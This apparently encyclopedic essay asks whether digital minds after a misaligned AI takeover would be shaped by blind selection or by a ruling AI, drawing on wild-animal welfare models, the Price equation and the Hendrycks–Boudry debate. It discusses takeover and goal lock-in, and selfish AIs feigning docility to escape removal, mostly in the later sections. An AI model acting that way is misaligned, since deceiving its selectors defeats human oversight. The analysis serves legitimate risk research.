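# Would digital minds after a misaligned AI takeover be shaped by natural selection or by the AI's own choices?

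## What do wild animals suggest about digital minds, and why might a ruling AI change the answer?

In a misaligned AI takeover, AI systems whose goals differ from human goals take control of the future from people. Many of the minds that exist afterward might be digital, meaning that they run on computers, whether or not they are conscious. There could be a great many of them because software is easy to copy. How their lives would go depends largely on what determines which of them exist and what they are like.

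Natural selection is change in a population because some heritable variants leave more descendants than others. It has shaped animal minds for hundreds of millions of years without anyone looking after the animals, and several writers have argued that the result is much more suffering than happiness. If they are right, wild animals are a discouraging precedent for any population of minds shaped by competition. But a ruling AI could choose which digital minds to make, copy and delete, while nobody makes such choices for animals in the wild.

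### Terms and cases

Welfare means how well or badly a life goes for the one who lives it, here mainly its balance of enjoyment and suffering. In *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995), the economist Yew-Kwang Ng made welfare calculable by imagining a curve that tracks how good or bad a creature feels from moment to moment, with good feelings above a neutral line and bad ones below it. The creature's welfare over a period is the area above the line minus the area below. A creature that perceives the world but never feels good or bad has zero welfare.

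Some digital minds may be in that position, or may perceive nothing at all. *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing extreme suffering in the future, notes that digital minds could suffer according to some theories of consciousness, but that philosophers dispute this. Statements below about the welfare of digital minds assume that they are conscious.

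Nick Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton*, introduced the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, one that can prevent threats to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and control the major features of its domain. A world republic, a world dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify. A singleton could still contain a huge variety of agents who pursue their own goals under its rule. An AI would have a motive to make such an order last. It judges every plan, including plans to modify itself, by its current goals, so it will tend to keep those goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk infers that the first AI able both to beat its rivals and to keep its goals from changing could cause "lock-in", a state of affairs that persists for a very long time.

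The comparison in this reference runs across three cases.

- Unowned replicators are digital minds that copy themselves, with variations, while no agent decides which copies persist. This is blind selection, and it is the case closest to wild nature.
- One ruling AI, a singleton, decides which minds to make, copy or remove. It acts as a selector, much as a breeder does, and the process is deliberate selection.
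- Several rival AIs each rule their own minds but compete with one another for resources or power. This is a multipolar outcome.

Competition can occur in all three, so its presence does not distinguish them. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future*, Guive Assadi distinguishes competition that someone sets up for a purpose, such as firms competing for customers under a state's laws, from competition that emerges from uncoordinated actions and serves nobody's purpose. His example of the second kind is the rise of farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than foragers did, so they grew more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Foragers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were worse nourished and sicker than the people they displaced, and most people would probably have rejected the change if they had been able to choose.

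### The argument from wild animals

An animal in a complicated environment meets too many situations for its genes to specify a response to each, so selection can favour animals that choose for themselves. Something then has to steer their choices towards reproduction. On Ng's account, pleasure and pain do this, since eating and mating feel good while injury and starvation feel bad. A lineage of dogs that did not suffer when injured would have died out.

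If a fish lays a million eggs over her lifetime and the population stays the same size, she and her mate can leave, on average, only two offspring that survive to breed. The other 999,998 die first, so nearly every life in that species is short. This fish is hypothetical, but some real animals lay similar numbers of eggs. A table that Ng reproduced from an earlier textbook lists 6,000 to 20,000 eggs per brood for the bullfrog, 8,500 per spawning for the American lobster, 500,000 to a million for the eastern oyster and two million for the common scallop. Starlings lay only four to six, so a smaller share of their offspring die before breeding, but it is still most of them.

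Many of these short lives end in starvation or predation before the animal can mate, which Ng took to be a major source of enjoyment for most species. He judged that an animal that avoids starvation and gets to mate probably has positive welfare, and that one that fails probably has negative welfare. In most species the failures outnumber the successes by dozens or thousands to one, so total suffering seems bound to exceed total enjoyment.

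The total depends mostly on two things that egg counts don't measure. The first is whether a larva a few hours old feels anything. If it doesn't, most of the 999,998 deaths drop out of the sum. The second is how bad a quick death is compared with the life before it. The post *Most animals have bad lives* bases the pessimistic case on this comparison, likening such a life to a pleasant day whose last ten minutes are torture. Someone who thinks a hatchling's death is brief and barely felt will reach a different total from the same egg counts.

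### Ng's cost model, and the error in it

Ng also made a more formal argument, and its conclusion, which he called the Buddhist Premise, did much to make the pessimistic view respectable. He starts by asking why starvation should hurt, since animals would still have a reason to prefer eating if eating brought a large pleasure and starving a small one.

Ng's answer was that feelings take energy and tissue. He assumed that each further unit of feeling takes more than the last, for enjoyment and suffering alike. Suppose that a feeling of strength *x* takes *x*² units of energy, and that an animal needs a gap of 10 between how success feels and how failure feels. A pleasure of 10 for success and nothing for failure takes 100 units. A pleasure of 5 for success and a pain of 5 for failure creates the same gap with 25 + 25 = 50 units. Selection favours the second arrangement because it uses less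 energy, so animals feel pain when they fail.

Failures usually outnumber successes, which changes the sums. Let *n* be the number of failures for each success. Let *C*ₑ be the resources that go into one success's enjoyment and *C*ₛ the resources that go into one failure's suffering, and let *E* and *S* be the amounts of feeling that result. Ng supposed that selection makes the gap *E* + *S* as wide as possible for a fixed total outlay of *C*ₑ + *nC*ₛ. The cost of suffering now arises *n* times over. At the optimum,

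*n* · *E*′(*C*ₑ) = *S*′(*C*ₛ),

where the primes stand for the extra feeling that one more unit of resources yields. With diminishing returns, this implies that *C*ₛ is smaller than *C*ₑ, so each failure suffers less than each success enjoys. Ng had not expected that, and he described it as a kind of "God-made" fairness between species: where failure is more likely, it hurts less relative to the joy of success. He still thought the head count would win. From a diagram he concluded that the total suffering of the failures, *nS*, exceeds *E* whenever *n* is greater than one.

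That step was wrong. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom*, corrected it, so Ng was a co-author of his own refutation, together with the Stanford economist Zach Groff. The optimum condition says that *n* equals *S*′/*E*′. Put that into the inequality *nS* > *E* and it becomes

*S* · *S*′ > *E* · *E*′.

Each side is half the slope of a squared function. Since *C*ₛ is smaller than *C*ₑ, the inequality is sure to hold if the square of the function flattens out as resources rise. Diminishing returns in the function itself are not enough. Suppose that the feeling produced is *C* raised to some power below one, which always gives diminishing returns. Here is what happens with eight failures for every success, counting one failure's suffering as 1:

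| Feeling from resources *C* | Enjoyment of the one success | Suffering of the eight failures | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| *C* to the power 3/4 | 512 | 8 | Enjoyment, 64 to 1 |
| *C* to the power 1/2 | 8 | 8 | Even |
| *C* to the power 1/4 | 2 | 8 | Suffering, 4 to 1 |

Groff and Ng give the exponent 3/4 as their counterexample, and the other two rows apply the same condition. A modest change in the curve changes the result from a large surplus of enjoyment to a clear surplus of suffering. Groff and Ng found no obvious biological evidence about which curve is right. More failures mean more sufferers but less suffering for each, and either effect can be larger. They concluded that evolutionary theory alone should leave people agnostic.

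Groff and Ng then tried a logarithmic curve, by analogy with perception, since people notice the difference between lines of 10 and 11 centimetres about as easily as between lines of 100 and 110. Each animal gets a fixed budget *M* for feeling, and a constant α governs how readily resources turn into feeling. For species in which nearly all offspring fail, net suffering per animal approaches ln((α*M* + 1)/2), so suffering predominates when α*M* is above 1 and enjoyment when it is below. Groff and Ng tentatively concluded that animals with more intense experience may lean more towards suffering. However, when α*M* is below 1 and almost every offspring fails, their formula for *C*ₛ drops below zero, which can only mean that the offspring that fail do not suffer at all. Enjoyment predominates in that case because the many animals that die young feel nothing bad.

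### What the correction leaves standing

In his plain-language summary, *How much do wild animals suffer* (2019), Groff wrote that the new paper does not show that enjoyment predominates. He also noted that academic and popular writings often cited several sources for the claim that suffering dominates, all of which cited Ng's 1995 paper. The correction refutes the claim that the economics of selection guarantees a surplus of suffering, but it does not affect the egg counts or the judgement, for those who share it, that an early death by starvation makes for a bad life.

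Both versions of the model also treat feelings as rewards for success and penalties for failure. Groff and Ng say the model would be less informative if emotions mainly regulate mood or focus attention. A 2026 essay, *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments*, develops this objection against readers who took the correction as good news. An animal that got used to hunger would stop foraging while it still lacked food, so selection doesn't favor dulling hunger, however common it is. Sea turtles are also a problem for the model. They can have hundreds of offspring, most of which die early, but a survivor may live another 50 to 80 years and needs pain to protect its limbs throughout. Selection fits the pain system to the survivors, and the hatchlings that get eaten have the same system. Mayflies, which live a day or two as adults, are a better candidate for mild pain.

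The essay adds chronic conditions such as internal parasites and arthritis in old age. It also makes a point that seems right: an animal in constant pain can often still breed, while one in constant bliss would probably stop doing what survival requires. These are good reasons to distrust any reassurance from the model, but they don't settle whether suffering outweighs enjoyment overall either. The essay recommends staying uncertain or studying the lives of particular species, and quotes Groff as agreeing that this sort of argument "deserves relatively low epistemic weight". The evidence from wild animals is very strong on how many die young, fairly strong on how much hardship the rest face, and weak on the overall balance of suffering and enjoyment.

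### Four features of the precedent

For a comparison with digital minds, the overall total is less useful than the conditions behind it, because a population of digital minds might share some of those conditions and lack others. This reference divides the natural precedent into four conditions, a division that none of the works above makes.

1. Surplus births and early death. Parents produce many more offspring than can survive, and the surplus dies young. Fitness, the expected number of descendants a variant leaves, can rise while welfare falls. Ng's invented example has ten offspring per adult, of which three survive with a welfare of +2 each and seven die with −1 each, for a total of −1. Cut the births to five, let two survive, and the total is +1. The population still doubles every generation, but the variant with ten offspring trebles and takes over.

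2. Life near subsistence. Numbers grow until food, space or enemies stop them, so even the survivors live close to the edge. Faunalytics' *Should Humans Prevent Wild Animal Suffering*, a research summary from an animal-advocacy organisation, gives the case of deer: rescue a herd from winter starvation and more of them compete for the same scant food the next season.

3. Feelings fitted only to reproduction. Pleasure and pain have whatever strength helped an animal's ancestors to leave descendants. If an agonising signal works slightly better than a mild one at the same cost, selection favours the agony.

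4. No agent who minds the result. Clutch sizes reflect the chances of the genes, and the welfare of the brood does not enter into it. When the outcome is terrible, no one in the process notices and changes it.

Some of the conditions that cause wild animals to suffer can change while others remain. Faunalytics describes programmes that catch feral cats, sterilise them and return them to their territory. In unmanaged colonies, most kittens die before adulthood. People sterilise the cats because they care what happens to them, and this reduces surplus births, but the cats keep the same capacity for hunger and fear.

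### What a ruling AI might change

Unowned replicators could have all four features, provided they vary, inherit their variations and differ in how many copies they leave. *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering*, on the website Reducing Suffering, extends the worry to virtual worlds where simulated animals live under Darwinian conditions. Assadi considers digital minds that compete as workers and expects uncontrolled competition to change them quickly, since they might be easy to copy and modify. They could come to enjoy their work more, or to be more afraid of underperforming. In an extreme case that he takes from Bostrom, they stop being conscious altogether because consciousness does not help them compete.

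A ruling AI has options that natural selection lacks, and for its own reasons it might remove surplus births, subsistence and feelings fitted to reproduction. It can decide how many minds to make, and if it can copy one that already works, it may have no need for a million attempts that mostly fail. It can keep the population below what its resources would support, or crowd its computers to the limit. It can also fit a mind's feelings to a task.

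Under a ruling AI, as under natural selection, there might well be no concern for suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk observes that most of the goals an agent could have give suffering no weight, for or against. An AI with such goals would know what its minds went through and could change it, but would have no reason to unless their suffering interfered with those goals. If there were several rival AIs, each could do the same for its own minds, as far as competition allowed.

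A ruling AI might choose to bring back even the features it can remove. Bostrom points out that a singleton could reshape its population's fitness function, the rule that determines which variants spread, to avoid evolutionary paths that end badly. He also remarks that a superintelligent singleton might use evolutionary algorithms, which generate many variants and keep the best, if they served its goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk adds a possible motive. A civilisation that wanted to predict what other intelligent species are like might simulate their evolution in detail, including many generations of sentient creatures, and might leave the suffering in to keep the simulation accurate or to save effort.

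## When does a population evolve by natural selection?

Digital minds that copy themselves with no one in charge would follow the natural precedent only so far as natural selection acted on them, and in some populations of competing copiers there is almost no selection pressure. Perry Metzger predicted that natural selection would reign indefinitely, because there is selection pressure wherever actors compete for limited resources and can pass on their characteristics. He likened getting rid of it to getting rid of gravitation. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed this in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). Metzger had not asked how much selection pressure there would be.

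### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions. Members of a population must differ from one another (variation), some variants must leave more descendants than others (differential fitness), and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that affect how many descendants they leave (heredity).

If any one of these conditions is missing, natural selection doesn't change the population, though copying and competition may continue. Suppose a million exact copies of one mind compete for room on the same computers. Half of them lose and disappear, the winners copy themselves to fill the gap, and the population is again a million copies of the same mind. Now suppose the copies differ in how hard they work, but each gets exactly one successor. The mix stays the same. Or suppose the hardest workers get ten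 successors each, but every successor starts from the same original file. The successors then don't inherit whatever made those workers more successful.

John Maynard Smith, another evolutionary biologist, drew up a similar list: multiplication, heredity and variability (inexact copying). Freitas and Merkle (2004) repeat his list in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of machines that build copies of themselves, and distinguish two kinds of replicator. Those that copy themselves exactly are only "units of selection", because existing types can become more or less common but no new types appear. "Units of evolution" also produce new types for selection to work on.

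### The Price equation

Lewontin's conditions tell us whether selection operates. An equation that George Price, a chemist who had turned to genetics, published in the early 1970s tells us how much it changes. Take any trait, and let *z* be its value in each individual. Let *w* be the individual's relative fitness, meaning its number of descendants divided by the population's average. From one generation to the next, the average value of the trait changes by

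Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E[*w*(*z*′ − *z*)],

where *z*′ is the average value among the individual's offspring and E is the average over all parents. The notation differs slightly from that of Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, but the two terms are the same.

Cov(*w*, *z*) is the selection term. Covariance measures how much two quantities rise and fall together, so this term is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more descendants, negative when they leave fewer, and zero when the trait makes no difference. The rest, the transmission term, adds up how far offspring differ from their own parents, giving more weight to parents with more offspring. It is zero when copying is exact.

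If type A has a fitness of 1.1, type B has a fitness of 1.0, and each makes up half of the population, average fitness is 1.05. In the next generation A's share is 0.5 × 1.1 / 1.05, or 52.4%, and B's is 47.6%. The Price equation gives the same increase of 2.4 percentage points. If *z* is 1 for A and 0 for B, the average of *z* is A's share. The covariance term is 0.024, and the transmission term is zero because every copy is exact.

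If one in twenty of A's copies instead comes out as a B, the transmission term becomes −0.026, which outweighs selection. A's share falls to 49.8% even though A is still the fitter type. If this continues, A's share settles at 45%. If more than one in eleven of A's copies came out as a B, A would die out.

The trait can also be welfare. In Ng's example from the previous section, large broods had three survivors and a total welfare of −1, while small broods had two survivors and a total welfare of +1. If the population starts with equal numbers of each kind of parent, their relative fitnesses are 1.2 and 0.8, and the covariance between brood welfare and fitness is −0.2. Average brood welfare therefore drops from 0 to −0.2 in one generation and then keeps falling towards −1. If the number of survivors had not varied with welfare, the covariance would have been zero and selection would not have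 changed average welfare.

Because the equation uses relative fitness, selection does not favour a trait that helps everyone equally. Yudkowsky gives the example of a gene for heroism that saves its whole species from extinction. Carriers benefit no more than non-carriers, so the gene does not become more common. Likewise, a digital mind that kept the power on for a whole data centre would gain no advantage over neighbours that did nothing to help.

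The smaller the advantage, the longer a change takes. With a 10% advantage, the ratio of A to B grows by a factor of 1.1 in each generation. For A to go from 1% of the population to 99%, that ratio has to rise from 1:99 to 99:1, a factor of 9,801, which takes about 96 generations. With an advantage of one part in 100 million, the same change takes about 920 million generations.

### Corporations and self-copying machines

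Although corporations compete, sometimes die and occasionally spin off new firms, Yudkowsky thought that they barely evolve because their heredity is so weak. Much of a corporation's character comes from its leading officers, who can't be copied into a new firm. If a firm's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, the effects of selection can accumulate over no more than about four generations. DNA, by contrast, is copied with about one error per 100 million bases per generation. A gene with a 3% advantage therefore has time to spread, which takes about 768 generations on his figures, and another gene that depends on it can then arise.

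Bankruptcy removes bad firms, but removal alone isn't enough for evolution by natural selection. Stars that explode soon after they form also disappear, and later stars don't inherit durability from the survivors. People design the complicated, effective features of firms, and bankruptcy only adds a little filtering afterwards. One reader, following Eric Beinhocker's *The Origin of Wealth*, objected that business plans are what evolves, since firms can copy one another's plans without having offspring. Another doubted that people pass plans to one another accurately enough. That seems right for people, but it would not hold for minds that can exchange files.

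Self-copying nanodevices, which are molecular-scale machines that build more of themselves, have the opposite problem, because they could copy themselves so exactly that there would be no variation to select. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, proposed encrypting their building instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble the whole text. A copying error would then end a lineage instead of altering it. Freitas and Merkle describe a simpler safeguard, in which construction stops if a checksum, a number computed from the instructions, is wrong.

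Some errors might get past such protection. A prion is a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold in the same way, with no change to any gene. By analogy, a device whose arm fails to grab one particular carbon atom might build offspring whose arms have the same fault, even though the instructions stay intact. Yudkowsky supposed that such a fault happened to let the device copy itself every 999.99999 seconds instead of every 1,000. The difference in reproduction is tiny, so the covariance is too.

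That part of the argument is weaker than it looks. By the arithmetic above, the faulty device would need roughly a billion generations to go from 1% to 99% of the population, but at 1,000 seconds each, those would take only about 32,000 years if births and deaths continued steadily. The stronger argument is that births would stop. A device that doubles its numbers every 1,000 seconds needs fewer than 270 doublings to outnumber the atoms in the visible universe, so it would run out of material within days. Over 270 generations, the faulty type's share would rise from 1% by less than three millionths of a percentage point. After that, few devices would die to make room for new ones, because diamond is very stable. Yudkowsky estimated that less than one more generation might pass between the time the devices finished consuming the Earth and the death of the Sun.

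### Yudkowsky's conditions and digital minds

Yudkowsky ended with a list of what a population needs for selection to build complex adaptations. The left column below paraphrases the list, and the right column applies it to unowned digital minds, which he did not discuss.

| Condition | Unowned digital minds |
|---|---|
| They replicate | Yes, if they can get computers to run on |
| Their characteristics differ substantially | Not through copying errors, but learning, editing and different origins could make them differ |
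| Their rates of reproduction differ substantially | Probably, since one mind could run a million copies while another runs none |
| Characteristics and reproduction stay correlated | Only while the same traits keep winning computers |
| Traits pass accurately down many generations | Almost perfectly for plain copies, perhaps poorly for minds that redesign their successors |
| Newcomers often make up a large share of the breeding population | Only if older minds often stop running or the supply of computers grows quickly |
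| All this lasts for many generations | Possibly, since one generation might take an hour or less |

Variation is the condition on which digital minds differ most from animals. Errors in copying DNA constantly supply new variants, but a computer can compare a file with spare copies and repair it. A population of plain copies would therefore soon consist of whichever starting type copied fastest, and selection would then stop.

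But digital minds need not stay identical copies. A mind that learns changes over a day's work, and if it copies itself with its memories included, its copies inherit the changes. Freitas and Merkle, who wanted replicators that can't evolve, judged that machines become less safe as they pass richer stores of memory to their offspring, and safer if different kinds of machine can't exchange hereditary information. Digital minds could pass on their memories and exchange hereditary information, both without loss of accuracy. One skill or drive might then spread through many otherwise unrelated minds, as a gene can spread through many strains of bacteria. A reader of Yudkowsky's post worried more about evolution in nanodevices' software than in their hardware, because software can copy itself quickly and accurately for many generations.

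Natural selection also requires some new variants to work. Human designs often break when altered at random, and Freitas and Merkle hoped to use this brittleness as a safeguard. It would probably keep a population of ordinary computer programs from evolving. Living things are less brittle because they descend from ancestors that survived many small alterations. A mind that runs on a trained neural network is also much less brittle, because such networks usually keep working after small changes to the numbers inside them, and developers routinely adapt them by further training.

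An unowned population wouldn't necessarily keep its copying exact, either. Another comment under Yudkowsky's post argued that a replicator with encrypted instructions must spend effort decoding them and can't adapt to parasites or new surroundings, so rivals without encryption might displace it. Some computer viruses encrypt themselves to hide from antivirus software, then change their own code by design. The objection is fair where nobody is in charge, though it assumes enough turnover for the rivals to win. It doesn't address what a ruling AI could do to keep its minds' goals fixed.

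#### How accurate copying affects which type wins

Copying accuracy affects which kind of mind wins, as well as how fast the population changes. Harris pictures a landscape in which each place is a possible genetic type and its height is that type's fitness. Copying errors scatter offspring around their parents' location. On a tall, narrow peak, many offspring land on the low ground nearby, so a population on a lower but broader hill can outgrow the one on the peak. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", and experiments with evolving viruses have confirmed it.

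Harris's formula for bell-shaped fitness peaks gives an idea of the size of the effect. With two heritable traits, if the typical copying error is as wide as the peak, the population multiplies at only 38% of the rate its fittest type could manage alone. If the peak is ten times as wide as the typical error, the population reaches 90%. A population on the wider peak would therefore outgrow one on the narrow peak even if the wider peak were only half as high, since it would multiply at 45% of the narrow peak's maximum rate rather than 38%. With near-perfect digital copying, this advantage for robust types disappears, and the fittest type wins regardless of how sensitive it is to copying errors or how good its life is.

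#### Minds that design their successors

Digital minds might also redesign their successors instead of copying themselves. Harris built his model for this case, assuming that an AI's descendants may have little in common with it after even one generation. Fisher's fundamental theorem, the classic result that average fitness never falls, holds only without mutation, and Harris gives a simple case in which it fails completely. If each program designs exactly one successor, and every successor is worse than its parent at winning resources, fitness falls with every generation because there are no competing variants for selection to act on.

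He then proves that fitness does settle at the highest reachable value if fitness has an upper limit and every program has at least some fixed minimum chance of producing a line of exact copies of itself. Unowned minds could plausibly meet the second condition, because plain copying is about the easiest thing a program can do. So although redesign weakens heredity, an occasional line of exact copies can be enough to restore it. The theorem assumes a simplified world in which AIs do not communicate or adapt their designs to one another, and in which people allocate the computing power. But the result does not depend on how computing power is allocated, so it could also apply to a future in which people had no say.

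#### Turnover

Digital minds could more easily meet the condition that the nanodevices fail to meet. Diamond machines last, but a computer can delete one mind and start another in moments. The speed of evolution depends on how quickly newcomers come to make up a large share of the population. Suppose that half of all minds stop running each day and new copies replace them. A variant with a 10% advantage then goes from 1% to 99% of the population in a little over six months. If only 1% of minds are replaced each year, the same change takes nearly 10,000 years. If nobody deleted minds and they had filled every available computer, the population would be like Yudkowsky's finished nanodevices. It could stay crowded and unhappy for a very long time and barely evolve.

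### One round of selection

A comment on Yudkowsky's post accepted that his conditions may be necessary for complex structures to evolve, but argued that evolution can matter without them. The commenter's example was a population of nanodevices that copy themselves until a separate circuit stops them. If a mutation leaves one device's offspring without a working circuit, they keep multiplying, so a single step of selection can have a dramatic effect without creating any new structure.

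A calculation supports this claim. If a trillion devices have stopped copying and one mutant keeps doubling every 1,000 seconds, its descendants are as numerous as all the others after 40 doublings, or about 11 hours. After 50 doublings, or 14 hours, they make up 99.9% of the population. A slight improvement took a billion generations to spread among these machines, but a broken switch takes fewer than a hundred because it gives the mutant a far larger advantage.

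The commenter's other example was interstellar colonists who burn resources recklessly to travel faster. They may be very rare at first and still come to dominate the frontier, an idea that goes back to the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson's *Biting Evolution Bullets* describes when this sort of selection could take hold. While the region around Earth is still growing quickly, later and richer expeditions can overrun colonists who misbehave. As growth slows, such reprisals become harder. Once enough colonists with enough different personalities are moving outward fast enough, threats and rewards from the centre no longer influence what happens at the frontier.

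The colonists are a less clear case than the switch. How soon the reckless ones dominate depends on how much faster they are, and the comment includes no figure. A small advantage has little effect in a few rounds. For example, a variant that starts as one in a million and has a 10% advantage is still fewer than three in a million after ten generations. One-round selection needs a big difference in reproduction, as well as empty space or rapid turnover. The harmful variant must also already exist or be a small change away from one that does.

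This last requirement is weaker than it sounds, because breaking a mechanism usually takes fewer changes than building one. For example, digital minds might be designed to refuse to copy themselves when there would be too little computing power for every copy to run comfortably. Even if that design were sophisticated, a single careless edit could remove the refusal. If the edited mind had room to expand, its copies would soon outnumber the other minds and keep multiplying until all the minds were short of computing power.

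Yudkowsky's claim that new complex adaptations need long selection also holds up for blind selection, and attempts to evolve things on computers support it. *Conditions for Major Transitions in Biological and Cultural Evolution* (2018) accepts that variation, heredity and selection are enough for limited evolution, but argues that they are not enough for the open-ended kind that keeps producing novelty. It points out that current simulations eventually produce less and less as they keep running. A population of digital minds could meet all three of Lewontin's conditions and still never evolve anything very new.

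However, the claim applies less to such minds than to animals, because digital minds' variants need not be random. Yudkowsky himself said that people supply corporations with complicated "mutations" ready-made, and a digital mind could do the same for its successors. Complicated minds could then result even if selection among those designs were brief.

The one-round claim matters more for the welfare of digital minds. Animals took a very long time to evolve nervous systems capable of agony. The minds that exist after a takeover would start from AI systems that were already complex, with whatever capacity for suffering those systems had. Selection could then increase suffering by spreading the minds that already had this capacity, or by removing some limit that had protected them, without the capacity having to evolve first.

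A bad outcome requires even less evolution than that. Life near subsistence, one of the four features of the natural precedent, doesn't require heritable differences. Identical replicators that copy themselves without restraint fill their computers and run short of resources, much as the nanodevices use up the planet. Heritable differences matter when only some minds limit their copying, because those that don't can come to dominate within a few dozen rounds of copying.

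Feelings that serve only reproduction take longer to evolve, though perhaps not very long. If 1% of minds have a stronger pain signal and are copied 10% more often because of it, the signal reaches 99% of minds in about 96 generations, or four days at one generation an hour. Yudkowsky's conditions are an obstacle only to a more complex trait, such as a new kind of suffering that depends on many coordinated changes, and only if no mind designs the trait.

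One round of selection could spread a variant that lives well as quickly as one that lives badly. Whether selection raises or lowers welfare depends on the covariance between welfare and copying among the minds that exist when uncontrolled copying begins, and nobody has measured it. There is some reason to fear that it would be negative, since a mind that tolerates crowding and spends no computing power on enjoyment can run more copies on the same machines. But a mind that enjoys its work might also do it better and so win more computers.

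## Is selection by an intelligent ruler still natural selection?

If a ruling AI decides which digital minds to copy, whether minds with higher welfare are copied more often depends on what the AI wants the copies for. The philosophers Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* begins with selection by people. Darwin starts with methodical selection, in which breeders choose parents to produce a result they have in mind. He then turns to unconscious selection, in which people alter a breed without meaning to, by favouring certain animals or plants. Those cases prepared his readers for natural selection, which needs no chooser.

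Darwin also wrote that breeders can select only on traits they can see from the outside, while nature acts on every internal organ. He added that man selects "only for his own good" and nature for the good of the creature. The claim about nature is true only if "good" means success at surviving and breeding. Ng's large broods are good in that sense, and they spread even though their members fare worse in total than those of small broods. The claim about breeders is true as it stands, because people choose the parents for their own reasons, which may have nothing to do with how the offspring fare.

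### Hendrycks's argument

In 2023 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued that AI systems already meet Lewontin's three conditions. In *The Selfish Machine*, a plain-language version of his paper with Friederich, Boudry (2025) illustrates the conditions with familiar products. Language models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini differ from one another. They form lines of descent, such as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3.5. The market keeps the successful ones and drops the others.

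Hendrycks inferred that AIs will tend to become selfish, because natural selection usually produces creatures that preserve themselves, gather resources and push rivals aside. Altruism evolves mainly among relatives or between partners who can repay favours. Hendrycks did not expect those conditions to hold between people and AIs that surpass them at everything.

But people choose which AIs to build, much as breeders choose which dogs to breed. Hendrycks set aside the distinction between natural and artificial selection in an appendix, arguing that it has little theoretical importance in biology. Boudry and Friederich concede that he is right about the biology, since Lewontin's conditions require only that some variants leave more descendants than others, whatever the cause. Hendrycks also thought that the choosers had little freedom, because companies and governments that want to beat their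 rivals will adopt the most effective agents they can get. He expected those agents to be deceptive, power-seeking and only weakly bound by moral rules.

Biologists aren't interested in the distinction between natural and artificial selection, but that settles only what to call the process. The argument from competition is stronger, because a breeder who must match every rival has few real choices. It doesn't apply to a singleton, though, because a singleton has no rivals.

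### More and less Darwinian populations

Boudry and Friederich's reply starts from the work of the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treated Lewontin's conditions as a minimum that populations can meet to different degrees. He described an abstract "Darwinian space" whose dimensions include how accurately individuals copy themselves, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. In paradigmatic cases, small variations are plentiful, copying is accurate but imperfect, and fitness changes gradually. Marginal cases lack some of these features. For example, empires grow and shrink according to their strengths but have no clear offspring, and most computer viruses spread at different rates without mutating.

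AI development is some way from a standard case of natural selection. Developers borrow ideas from other companies, so lines of descent mix. Bacteria also swap genes, but animals mostly inherit from their parents. Engineers can replace a whole design at once, while organisms usually change in small steps. Most importantly, engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it, and they decide which results to keep. Boudry and Friederich think guiding selection matters more than guiding variation. A breeder who has to wait for random mutations can still produce a docile breed by choosing which animals reproduce.

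They wrote mainly about human developers. The last column below extends their comparison to a ruling AI.

| | Wild animals | Animals under a breeder | Digital minds under a ruling AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Random mutation and the mixing of parents' genes | Mostly the same, with some gene editing | The AI's own designs, or random changes if it finds them useful |
| Size of each change | Usually small | Usually small | Any size |
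| Inheritance | From parents | From parents | From any mind whose parts the AI reuses |
| Who decides which variants reproduce | Nobody | The breeder | The ruling AI |
| What the chooser can inspect | There is no chooser | Outward traits and, recently, genes | Possibly the whole mind |

Darwin's contrast between breeders and nature would not hold for a ruling AI. Such an AI could act on the internal workings of the digital minds it rules, as nature acts on internal organs, while selecting for its own good, as a breeder does.

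Boudry and Friederich expect blind selection to have less influence as intelligence grows. Humans and their livestock already make up more than 96% of total mammal mass, so people partly control the evolution of most mammals by weight. They doubt that AIs far more intelligent than people would submit to a "bumbling process" that nobody guides. They also suggest that people or AIs could one day end excess births and constant early death among wild creatures. Even if an AI could do this, one with indifferent goals would lack the motive.

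### Domestication, and going feral

Biologists most often define domestication as human control over which animals breed. A population goes feral when the animals regain that control. House cats are at best partly domesticated by this standard, since most choose their own mates.

Domestication can select against traits that competition in the wild favours. Breeders have selected many kinds of dog for meekness, and people often kill dogs that attack humans, or at least stop them from breeding. This process meets all three of Lewontin's conditions, yet it selects against aggression. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of natural selection. They say he shows that AIs meet the minimal definition, then draws conclusions that follow only if the selection is blind.

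They make a related point about "selfish genes", the biologist Richard Dawkins's idea of treating genes as if they were trying to spread themselves. Breeders' preferences already explain a cocker spaniel's floppy ears, so there is no need to describe its genes as tricking people into copying them by producing those ears. Likewise, to predict which traits will spread among digital minds with a ruler, it is more useful to ask what the ruler wants than what would help a piece of code persist.

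Boudry and Friederich warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". Breeders have produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AIs for lethality while keeping full control of their reproduction. A ruler that controls a population's reproduction also need not treat it kindly, so a fully domesticated population could still be miserable.

Domestication may also leave older drives in place. Dogs still bite, and Boudry notes that cattle still kick and bleat in distress after thousands of years of breeding. He contrasts them with a cow in a Douglas Adams novel that was bred to want to be eaten. If a ruler selected digital minds only for output, any capacity for distress they had inherited could survive, as it has in cattle, although a ruler that edited minds directly could remove it much faster than breeders can.

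Hendrycks anticipated that a selfish AI that understood the selection criteria might pretend to be docile and so escape removal. Boudry and Friederich answer that such an AI would have to be selfish already, so the pretence can't explain how selfishness arises. A Darwinian explanation would need selfishness to build up over many generations without the selectors noticing and responding. That is a fair answer about origins, but it is less reassuring after a takeover, because by then at least one AI has pursued its own goals against the people selecting it, and other minds from the same lineage might share that disposition.

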